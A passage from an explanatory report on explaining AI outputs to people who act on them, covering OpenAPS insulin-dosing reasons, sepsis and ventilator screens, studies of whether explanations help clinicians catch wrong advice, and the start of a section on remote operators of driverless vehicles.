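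The program builds the reason from the same variables it uses to set the dose, so the reason is faithful. The documentation's human-written commentary on this decision gives a deviation of −30, an eventual glucose of 80 and a rate of −2.65. These figures are consistent with each other but don't match the output printed just above them, so they probably come from an earlier version of the software.

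A logged reason can describe the calculation correctly even when the sensor reading behind it is wrong. For example, someone who sleeps on their sensor restricts the blood flow around it, and the sensor may then report a fall in glucose that isn't happening, which would make the forecast wrong. OpenAPS limits the harm by recalculating with each new reading and cancelling the temporary rate if it is no longer appropriate.

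### The same decision in Nightscout

Many users follow these decisions in Nightscout, an open-source web page that charts glucose and shows other information in small boxes called pills. One pill shows the reason for the latest decision, and purple lines on the chart show the glucose forecast based on insulin alone. OpenAPS includes tools that convert the pump's history into Nightscout's format and upload glucose readings.

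The August 2017 code calculates that forecast in five-minute steps. Each step adds the expected effect of insulin and a share of the deviation, which falls to zero over an hour. With the inputs above, the line would fall from 110 to 104 after 15 minutes and 99 after 30, then level off at 96. The simpler formula gives 95 because it applies the full deviation for half an hour instead of gradually reducing it.

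This difference affects the dose calculation. The 2017 version bases its correction on the higher of the two forecasts, so the same inputs would give −1.05 units per hour instead of −1.15. The pump would deliver nothing either way, but an analyst who recomputed the decision with the wrong version would get a reason that didn't match the log.

OpenAPS advises users not to rely solely on the insulin-on-board pill on Nightscout's display, because it may not match the value in the dosing software. Many pumps count only the doses a user takes deliberately, whereas oref0 also counts temporary changes to the basal rate. After sending a command, OpenAPS requests confirmation from the pump and then checks that the new basal rate is running.

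### What a sepsis screen can trace

Nurses at UC San Diego can trace only part of an alert from COMPOSER, their sepsis model. If the alert lists lactate as a main input, a nurse can trace the value to a time-stamped laboratory result. Lactate's position on the list is harder to trace because COMPOSER is a neural network, and a separate calculation, such as Shapley values, has to estimate how much each input mattered.

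A line such as "lactate 4.1, main contributor" combines a measured lactate level with an estimate of how much it contributed to the sepsis score, and the two look equally certain on the screen. Anyone with a calculator can check the reason oref0 outputs for an insulin dose, but recomputing the sepsis score would confirm only the score, not that lactate was the main contributor.

### A two-level screen for ventilator settings

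A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe adequately. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a screen for software that will recommend ventilator settings, such as the volume of each breath and the number of breaths per minute. The software is part of IntelliLung, a project funded by the European Union. Resident physicians and intensive care nurses would use the screen on a tablet beside the ventilation monitor.

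The team began by studying how the software would be used and what clinicians wanted from it. They then sent future users a questionnaire with sketches of 17 kinds of explanation, and used the answers to choose five. Two of these appear on the main screen beside the recommendation:

- **Outlier warning.** A yellow triangle and a line of text name any input with a highly unusual value. The source would be the patient's measurements and a rule for what counts as unusual, which the team had not yet written.
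- **Output certainty.** A traffic light, a percentage and a label show how confident the software is. The source would be the model itself.

The main screen also has basic patient details and trends for important measurements. A button opens a second screen with the other three explanations in separate tabs:

- **Available input.** This tab lists which measurements the software had when it made the recommendation. The most detailed version adds each value and the time of measurement, and highlights old values in yellow.
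- **Feature importance.** Bars rank the seven inputs that influenced the recommendation most. One alternative shows all inputs, and another shows how their importance changed over previous recommendations.
- **Rule-based explanation.** An "if-then" sentence or a small decision tree approximates how the software reached its recommendation.

The screens were mock-ups, so none of these items could be traced to a patient or a model. A language model had generated the measurements, and the design did not depend on any particular algorithm. The study could therefore test whether people understood the layout, but not whether the explanations were true.

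Four physicians and four nurses from one German university hospital reviewed the mock-ups in two separate group sessions. The physicians were all anaesthesiology residents who had helped with earlier stages of the design. The nurses each had at least nine years of intensive care experience but had never seen the project before.

The physicians and nurses answered every comprehension question correctly and liked the main screen, but they disagreed about the second screen. For available input, the physicians chose the most detailed version and the nurses chose the least detailed, with one nurse writing "More is less." Most physicians strongly agreed that feature importance suited clinical work, though one asked what consequences to draw from the bars. The nurses mostly found feature importance easy to understand but tended to disagree that it suited their work.

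The physicians all wanted the rule-based explanation removed, though none found it hard to understand. They objected that it made the software look simpler than it was and could teach inexperienced staff rules that nobody had clinically validated. One called the result "false security". The researchers then left the explanation out of the nurses' session. The physicians' objection would not apply to oref0, where the displayed rule is the one that sets the dose.

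The clinicians also asked for these changes:

| Part of the screen | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the outlier warning | "Input Warning", because "outlier" could mean an abnormal clinical value | No change requested |
| Value that set off the warning | Not important to show | Important to show |
| When there is no warning | Display "No Input Warning" | Leave the space empty |
| After a warning | Open the list of inputs, values and times | Open the raw values, let staff acknowledge the warning and correct wrong values |
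| Old measurements | Let physicians judge whether a value is out of date | Not discussed |
| Available input | Move it out of the second screen into its own section | Show less information |

Jung and colleagues conclude that nurses and physicians need different amounts of detail. That seems plausible, but with only eight people, the study can't separate the effect of profession from that of familiarity with the project. Participants also answered the comprehension questions in groups, so one well-informed member could have answered for everyone. Nobody used the screen to treat a real or simulated patient, though the researchers plan to run experiments with patient cases later.

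### Which explanations clinicians prefer

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three explanations using real patient data. The software predicted whether a patient arriving at an emergency department in Pavia, Italy, with COVID-19 should be admitted or sent home. Ten clinicians from the same hospital, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each reviewed ten of the 50 cases, with two clinicians per case.

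One explanation was a Bayesian network, a model that shows its inputs as a diagram of linked probabilities. The other two explained a separate, opaque model. SHAP showed how far each input pushed the prediction towards "hospital" or "home". AraucanaXAI built a small decision tree from cases similar to the patient's. The tree matched the opaque model's prediction in 48 of the 50 cases. In the other two, it explained a prediction the model hadn't made, the kind of error the physicians in the ventilator study feared.

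The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision, which Bergomi and colleagues call understandability and actionability. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings were usually correlated (above 0.45), although not clearly for AraucanaXAI among emergency physicians or less experienced clinicians. The two clinicians who reviewed the same case often gave different ratings.

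The clinicians also chose a favourite explanation for each case:

| Group | Preferred SHAP | Preferred AraucanaXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 72% | Not reported in the text |
| Emergency medicine | 44% | 36% |
| Ten or more years of experience | 48% | 44% |

SHAP was the favourite in 58 of the 100 reviews, 50 of which came from each specialty. An emergency physician who thought aloud during the survey liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already use, so familiarity may explain some of the preferences. The two clinicians who thought aloud also read SHAP fastest, spending an average of 17 seconds on it, compared with 20 to 30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI.

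This study measured clinicians' preferences. Even "actionability" measures whether clinicians felt an explanation helped them, not whether they made better decisions with it. The difference matters because the researchers deliberately chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

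Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, and they are probably right to worry. But "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and for some of those patients a different decision would also have been reasonable. The clinicians always saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more trusting when they reached the wrong ones. They also gave their verdict only after reading all three explanations, so there was no earlier judgement to compare it with. The study therefore can't show whether SHAP, another explanation or the prediction itself persuaded them. The ratings don't fully support its conclusion that SHAP and AraucanaXAI are strong candidates for improving reliance.

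### What a bedside screen needs to show

A clinician who has to act on an output needs seven kinds of information:

| Information | Question it answers | Source in the decision trace |
|---|---|---|
| Current value and trend | Is the patient getting worse? | Latest measurements and earlier scores |
| Data age and gaps | Does the output reflect the patient now? | Measurement times, flags for missing or substituted values |
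| Main contributors | What should I check first? | Rules or feature attribution |
| Uncertainty | How often is an output like this wrong? | Model's probability, results from past patients |
| Intended population | Is the software meant for this patient? | Age, diagnosis and ward, compared with the stated use |
| Available actions | What can I do now? | Treatment protocol, device limits |
| Disagreement | How do I report that this looks wrong? | Clinician's response, with a time and a reason |

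A display can easily mislead viewers about how old its data is. LoopKit's *Nightscout Overview* describes the display for Loop, another open-source insulin system. If uploads stop, the main on-screen pill becomes "stale" after 15 minutes and no longer opens, which is a sensible warning. But the separate carbohydrate pill falls to zero within 5 to 10 minutes. A dash would be safer, because a parent watching from another room could take the zero to mean that a child has finished digesting a meal, when the display has simply stopped receiving data.

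A warning is more useful if it also shows how the data problem has affected the software. AAPS, an Android insulin system, shows a red sign under the glucose value when it receives duplicate readings. According to its manual, automatic dosing then stays off until the user fixes the problem. The physicians in the ventilator study were right about old values. A six-hour-old blood count may be fine for a stable patient but useless for one who is bleeding, so the screen should show the time of each value and leave the judgement to the clinician.

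Contributors are most useful as a list of things to check. If a very low blood pressure reading is the main reason for an alert, a nurse can measure it again before calling a physician. This would also partly answer the physician who asked what to do with the importance bars.

A certainty percentage means little unless the screen explains what it refers to. For a ventilator recommendation, "80% certain" could predict an 80% chance that the setting will improve the patient's oxygen level, or it could mean only that experienced physicians would choose that setting in 80% of similar cases. The screen should also state whether the percentage is calibrated.

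Neither the ventilator mock-up nor the explanations in the Pavia study show clinicians whether the patient belongs to the intended population. An outlier warning would catch only some of the patients who don't. The Pavia model was built for people with COVID-19, but someone with bacterial pneumonia might have an age, white cell count and chest X-ray score that are ordinary for that group. No single value would set off a warning, yet the prediction would have little basis. The software has to compare the diagnosis with the model's intended use, and if the two don't match, showing no prediction would be safer than showing one with a footnote.

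Recording disagreement should take one or two taps, but the options need to distinguish between "the measurement is wrong", "the measurement is right but I disagree" and "we are already treating this", because each calls for a different response from the analyst who reads them later. The nurses' request to correct wrong inputs is reasonable, provided that the software keeps the original value. OpenAPS uses disagreement before automatic dosing begins. It recommends that new users spend several days in "open loop" mode, in which the software only makes recommendations, and consider how often they disagreed with it when they set the maximum basal rate.

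### Alert fatigue and layers

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. Sepsis software is likely to cause it, since the Epic model was wrong about six of every seven hospital stays it flagged, approximately. Skimming is a natural response, but true alerts look much like false ones, so a clinician who skims could miss one.

Repeated alerts add to the problem. If software recalculates a score every 15 minutes and alerts each time the score is above the threshold, a patient whose score stays above it for six hours triggers 24 alerts. The nurses in the ventilator study wanted to be able to acknowledge warnings and tell new ones from old ones, which would reduce those 24 alerts to one. An acknowledged warning still has to return if the patient gets clearly worse, because the nurse acknowledged it based on earlier readings.

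Long explanations also take time to read. At the reading speeds in the Pavia study, reading all three explanations takes more than a minute per patient. An emergency physician with 20 patients would need over 22 minutes to read them once, and by then a model that updates every 15 minutes would have produced new scores. Participants in the study were thinking aloud, which slows reading, so routine reading would be faster, but physicians still could not read every explanation for every patient.

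Designers show details in layers. For example, oref0 makes up to 288 insulin decisions a day, and Nightscout keeps the reason for each one inside a pill, a small label on the screen, until someone opens it. The glucose value and its trend stay visible. Someone who sees an unexpected pause in insulin can open the pill to read the reason, then look up the rule in the code if they still don't understand it.

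People who need a detail may not open the layer that contains it. Jung and colleagues expect that nurses will probably not use the second ventilator screen, and they advise against putting necessary information only there. Yet their own mock-up shows only on that screen that measurements are missing. The main screen warns of an unusual carbon dioxide reading, but not of a missing one. A short line such as "2 inputs missing" beside the recommendation would fix this and take up little space.

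The main screen should also confirm that its checks have run, because an empty space looks the same whether the inputs are normal or the checking program has crashed. The nurses preferred an empty space when there was no warning, which leaves less to read. The physicians' "No Input Warning", in small grey type with the time of the last check, would let clinicians tell normal inputs from a crash.

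## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Explanations can make clinicians more willing to accept good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. An experiment therefore has to report both the share of correct outputs clinicians accept and the share of wrong outputs they reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, calls these correct adherence and corrective override. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, terms that *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also uses.

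Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians judge all 100 with and without explanations. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right answer and rejecting a correct one to a wrong answer, the results might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 15 of 20 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
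| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Right decisions | 77 | 79 |

These explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy, but the clinicians catch three errors instead of five because they have become more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs without looking would get 80 right, more than either group, but would catch no errors.

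The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the software is right. If it were right in only 60 cases and the percentages stayed the same, clinicians would make 64 correct decisions without explanations and 63 with them. Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. In the original example, explanations prevent four wrong rejections and cause two wrong acceptances, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

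A doctor who rightly rejects the software's diagnosis of pneumonia may still settle on the wrong disease. For doses, researchers often measure how far the advice shifted the doctor's decision, using (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose). If a doctor plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, the software advises 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the result is 0.25. This measures the advice's influence, which is good or bad depending on the advice.

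Good experiments on catching errors also need many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in the share of errors that clinicians reject, a study needs about 325 wrong outputs in each group. If the software is right 80% of the time, each group needs more than 1,600 decisions, and more still if the same few clinicians make all of them. Researchers usually plant extra errors instead, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

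### A biased model for respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues published one of the largest tests of this kind in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 states and randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without (231). Each clinician read nine written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

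Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those 11.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, and this improvement was not statistically significant.

Some clinicians missed faults in the models even though the heat maps showed them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from a model that researchers said predicted pneumonia but that really predicted age. The heat map highlights bones instead of lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

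Wrong advice can have a much larger effect than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment didn't compare advice with and without explanations, but it shows how many errors explanations might help clinicians catch.

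### Doses in intensive care

Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give a patient with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose both doses for 16 written cases. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

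| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Baseline | Baseline | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min | 83 seconds |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min | 79 seconds |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min | 83 seconds |

Seeing the AI's doses changed doctors' prescriptions significantly, but adding explanations made no substantial difference. The gap of 5 ml/h in fluid changes is negligible given standard deviations of 83 ml/h with the AI dose alone and 60 ml/h with explanations. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, which is a good reason not to rely on such ratings in other studies.

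The cases had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether the explanations' lack of influence was good or bad. If the AI's dose was sensible, doctors lost nothing by ignoring the reasons for it.

The same research group then tested clearly dangerous advice in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients. Four of the AI recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as sharply raising the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each physician chose doses, saw the AI doses with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise their choices. They also said whether they would stop the AI dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

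The physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of safe ones (21% to 37%). The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. In another part of the experiment, the nurse tried to talk physicians out of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time.

These results are much better than the radiologists', probably because the unsafe doses were extreme. An experienced doctor can recognise a huge overdose without help, whereas choosing the right category for a mammogram takes finer judgement. Every physician saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

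*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) gives some indication of whether physicians use explanations to catch errors. It analysed the 19 physicians with usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times per unsafe case (95% interval 861 to 1,063) and 704 times per safe one (593 to 814). If they had used the explanations to work out what was wrong, they should have looked at those more in unsafe cases too. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times per unsafe case (77 to 111) and 75 times per safe one (59 to 90), and these intervals overlap.

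The researchers conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" anyone from bad advice. That is a fair reading of the attention data, since the extra attention went mostly to the recommended dose. But 94 is a quarter more than 75, and they acknowledge having too few participants to detect a difference. Festor and colleagues add that physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice. The physicians may have already known enough about the patient to reject it.

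### Studies that favour explanations

In two recent experiments, clinicians made better decisions when they had explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses from the records of 40 patients, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Three specialists supplied the reference doses.

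| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Doses in the right direction and within 20% of the reference | Significantly lower than with explanations | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error with explanations was significantly lower than without AI (p < 0.01), and the benefit was concentrated in the four junior clinicians. The AI dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation by another 0.12, and neither step was significant by itself. These figures don't support the inference by He and colleagues that plain advice contributed little and that explanations may be indispensable. All the clinicians went through the three conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same patients three times. The clinicians' confidence rose significantly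 at both steps.

The explanations came from a method related to Shapley values that also credits pairs of inputs. Doctors found that some explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so the team added constraints that steered them towards what doctors would expect, without changing the dosing model. If the model had wrongly learned to lower insulin when glucose rises, the constraints could hide that mistake from clinicians. Specialists judged the revised explanations more correct, but their judgments show only that the explanations were more plausible, not that they described the model more faithfully.

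The experiment on skin cancer is stronger. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The software first gave only its diagnosis. In a later phase, it also named a visible feature that supported the diagnosis and highlighted where it was. Accuracy rose from 79.9% (95% interval 77.0% to 82.6%) to 82.7% (80.3% to 85.0%). The published p-value of 0.013 implies an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points for the gain, which averages just under one extra correct image for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

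The phase with explanations always came second here too. The 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker gained 2.3 points, which was not significant. Their results allow a rough count of both kinds of reliance because there were only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting a wrong one always gave the right one. Over 400 readings, agreement with the software rose from 342 to 355, while correct diagnoses rose by about nine. If the software gave the same diagnoses in both phases, the dermatologists must have accepted about 11 more correct outputs and two more wrong ones. These numbers are far too small to prove that the dermatologists caught fewer errors, but they follow the same pattern as the worked example.

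An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no significant gain over AI without explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the new version did better partly because it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, instead of all of them. That seems plausible, although the new classifier was also more accurate and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks.

Other positive results also leave it unclear whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a randomised study of strep throat in which AI-supported screens improved the judgements of 121 healthcare providers. The researchers intended all the advice to be correct, so the study did not test whether providers could catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study that gave clinicians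 both correct and incorrect advice. They performed better overall with explanations, but the review also includes the study among three it links to over-reliance or related biases.

### What the reviews count

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging software. Almost half of the studies appeared in 2025. For each outcome, the table shows the direction of the results in the studies that explicitly measured it.

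| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs, and their results were mixed. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as low risk for bias.

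The count of 23 positive results for decisions is also too high, because some of those results include the effect of the AI itself, not just the explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as positive, but the heat maps added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant.

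One of the negative safety results, from the Pavia study of COVID-19 admissions, is also doubtful because the study had no comparison without explanations. The review also reports the study's 86% agreement rate as if it covered only wrong predictions, when it included correct ones. The other negative result, from a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, is better evidence. In that study, more detailed explanations made the software harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

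Ud Din and colleagues count how many results point in each direction without pooling effect sizes, so a tiny benefit counts as much as a large one. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools results from 23 studies, but it compares clinicians with and without AI. Clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI (95% interval 58% to 74%) and 79% with it (71% to 88%), though the overall difference in accuracy was not significant. These results provide little evidence about explanations, since any benefit could come from the predictions alone.

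Newer studies provide stronger evidence than was available in 2023 that explanations can slightly improve average accuracy, at least when the software is usually right. They add much less evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Jabbour's test is still among the most informative because it included a systematically wrong model and compared clinicians with and without explanations.

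### Why explanations don't help more

The eye-tracking studies suggest that clinicians at least look at explanations, though they may not read them. In the mock intensive care room, physicians looked at each type of explanation three to six times as much as expected from its size on the screen. Dermatologists also made more eye fixations per image when explanations were present. In the intensive care dosing study, however, cases with explanations took only four seconds longer than cases with the AI dose alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

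Clinicians can look at an explanation without understanding it or finding it useful. Of the four explanations, the intensive care physicians looked most at a list of past patients who had influenced the AI, after adjusting for its size, but they rated it the least useful. They may have been trying to work out what it meant. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the software's outputs.

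Clinicians may instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people follow AI advice more, whether the explanations were good or bad. The insulin study fits this idea, since explanations significantly raised confidence but not accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also fits, because explanations improved participants' overall reliance, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The estimated difference was 0.143 (standard error 0.165), which is compatible with no difference or a moderate one.

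However, He and colleagues found some evidence that content matters. In ten cases, they shuffled the explanations so that none made medical sense. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. If any explanation were enough to reassure people, the nonsensical ones should have worked as well as the real ones. The result also shows that a bad explanation can put clinicians off a good dose.

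Explanations may also take too long to check. *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure among the causes of automation bias. But participants in the mock intensive care room had no time limit and still showed no clear sign of using explanations to investigate unsafe advice. The breast cancer study suggests that longer explanations can make matters worse. Testing this properly would require randomly assigning clinicians to different time limits, with and without explanations.

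Finally, an explanation may fail to reveal an error while making the wrong output look well supported. If software mistakes fluid in the lungs for pneumonia, its heat map will highlight the lungs, just as it would if the diagnosis were correct, so the clinician can discover the mistake only by examining the X-ray. Similarly, a list showing that lactate contributed most to the output doesn't reveal that the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples.

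That can't explain Jabbour's result, because the highlighted bones were a direct clue to the fault. Some clinicians may not have known how to interpret a heat map, or may have expected the highlighting to be imprecise. Misplaced reassurance is the best supported of the proposed causes, but none of these experiments tested them all against each other.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that seeing the explanation led some participants to the correct answer when both their first judgement and the AI prediction were wrong. The participants were lay people reading radiology reports, so clinicians may react differently.

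### Judging first, adding friction and showing uncertainty

If explanations mainly reassure people, it may be better to make clinicians think before they see the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing" as a way to encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. For example, the sepsis software could ask a nurse how worried she is about a patient before showing the score. She could then compare the score with her own answer, and the hospital could measure whether the software changed her mind.

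The physicians in the mock intensive care room decided on a dose before seeing the AI's, and they rejected most unsafe advice. Because all of them decided first, the experiment can't show whether this helped them reject the advice or whether the errors were just obvious. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians also diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs before seeing any AI output. Explanations then had a limited effect on their performance, although they found the support useful.

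It also takes time for clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the software's. Sepsis scores update four times an hour, so asking for a judgement before each one would be impractical. It would be more realistic to ask once, when a patient first crosses the alert threshold, but that wouldn't help with patients the software misses.

Both positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review came from designs that made the AI's advice harder to accept automatically. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately slows the user down. The other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting cases for different diagnoses, as opposing lawyers would. These designs are promising because they give the clinician reasons to doubt the output as well as to believe it, but two small successes are not enough to recommend either for general use.

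Showing a model's uncertainty can direct clinicians' attention to the cases that need it. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, from chest X-rays. The AI model did better on easy images and physicians did better on difficult ones. Results were better when the model read the X-rays first and passed those with uncertain readings to physicians than when either worked alone.

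Suppose the model and the physicians would each get 80 of 100 images right. The model assigns high confidence to its readings of 70 images and gets 63 of those right. Physicians read the other 30 and get 24 right, which brings the total to 87. Accuracy improves, but nobody checks the 70 high-confidence readings, seven of which are wrong. A biased model like the one in Jabbour's experiment could assign high confidence to most of its errors. Hospitals using this approach would need physicians to check a random sample of the high-confidence readings.

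### From vignettes to real patients

Most of these experiments used written cases, old records or stored images. This let researchers give everyone the same wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. But participants couldn't examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see what happened, and they knew their mistakes would harm nobody. The experiment in a mock intensive care room was more realistic, but it used mannequins as patients.

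The few studies in clinical care are less encouraging than the vignette studies. Ud Din and colleagues found only one that tested explanations in live use, in an emergency department with 45 physicians. The software was accurate and showed heat maps, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This could mean they ignored useful advice or were already right in most cases.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes another problem that stored images hide, which is variation between operators. When twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The operators' own biopsy decisions were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2% after. With only five patients, the result may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that an explanation of the model's reasoning can leave out an error caused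 by a poor scan.

Even a large set of real decisions can't show whether clinicians catch the AI's errors unless someone establishes the right answers. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had already seen the list, so this high agreement could reflect good advice, over-reliance or both. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A hospital could do this for a sample of patients without giving anyone deliberately bad advice.

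Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the insulin software since December 2022, and doctors there press a button to see the explanation for a recommended dose. The hospital could log whether doctors open the explanation more often when the dose is wrong, which would test its value better than another questionnaire.

None of the experiments described here measured whether explanations reduced deaths, complications or other harm to patients. None followed clinicians for months to see whether they stopped reading explanations or became worse at spotting errors on their own. The experiments also didn't measure how long it took to correct a wrong output, which matters greatly when a drug is already being infused. The errors they tested were in advice that clinicians could see. When sepsis software fails to flag a patient, there is usually no explanation to read, and the clinician has to notice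 the illness without an alert.

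## Displays for remote operators and people in the vehicle

A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has usually met the patient, but a remote operator often connects to an unfamiliar car on an unfamiliar street and has only seconds to work out what is happening.

Much of the public information about remote operators' work comes from one inquiry. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run automated vehicles on American roads and asked how their remote operators work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the Senate hearing the next day, where Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its remote operators are in the Philippines. The companies, including Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, then replied in writing. They have an obvious interest in making the operators' role look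 small, and their letters contain few figures that an outsider could check.

### A request for remote assistance, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a hotel entrance where cones and a handwritten sign block its lane. In their letters, the companies describe roughly the same sequence of steps for such a case.

1. The ADS detects a situation that it may be misreading. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and then send a request. Waymo's cars may send one while still driving, even when the ADS could confidently carry on.
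2. Dispatch software passes the request to a free operator. At Waymo this has to be someone certified for that type of request, who afterwards returns to a pool and may get the next request from a different car.
3. The operator sees live video, often beside a drawn view of the road and the objects the car has detected. If the video shows a person holding the sign and the drawing shows only cones, the operator knows what the car has missed.
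4. The car sends its question. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The operator answers, for example by approving the plan or by suggesting two lane changes to get around the blockage.
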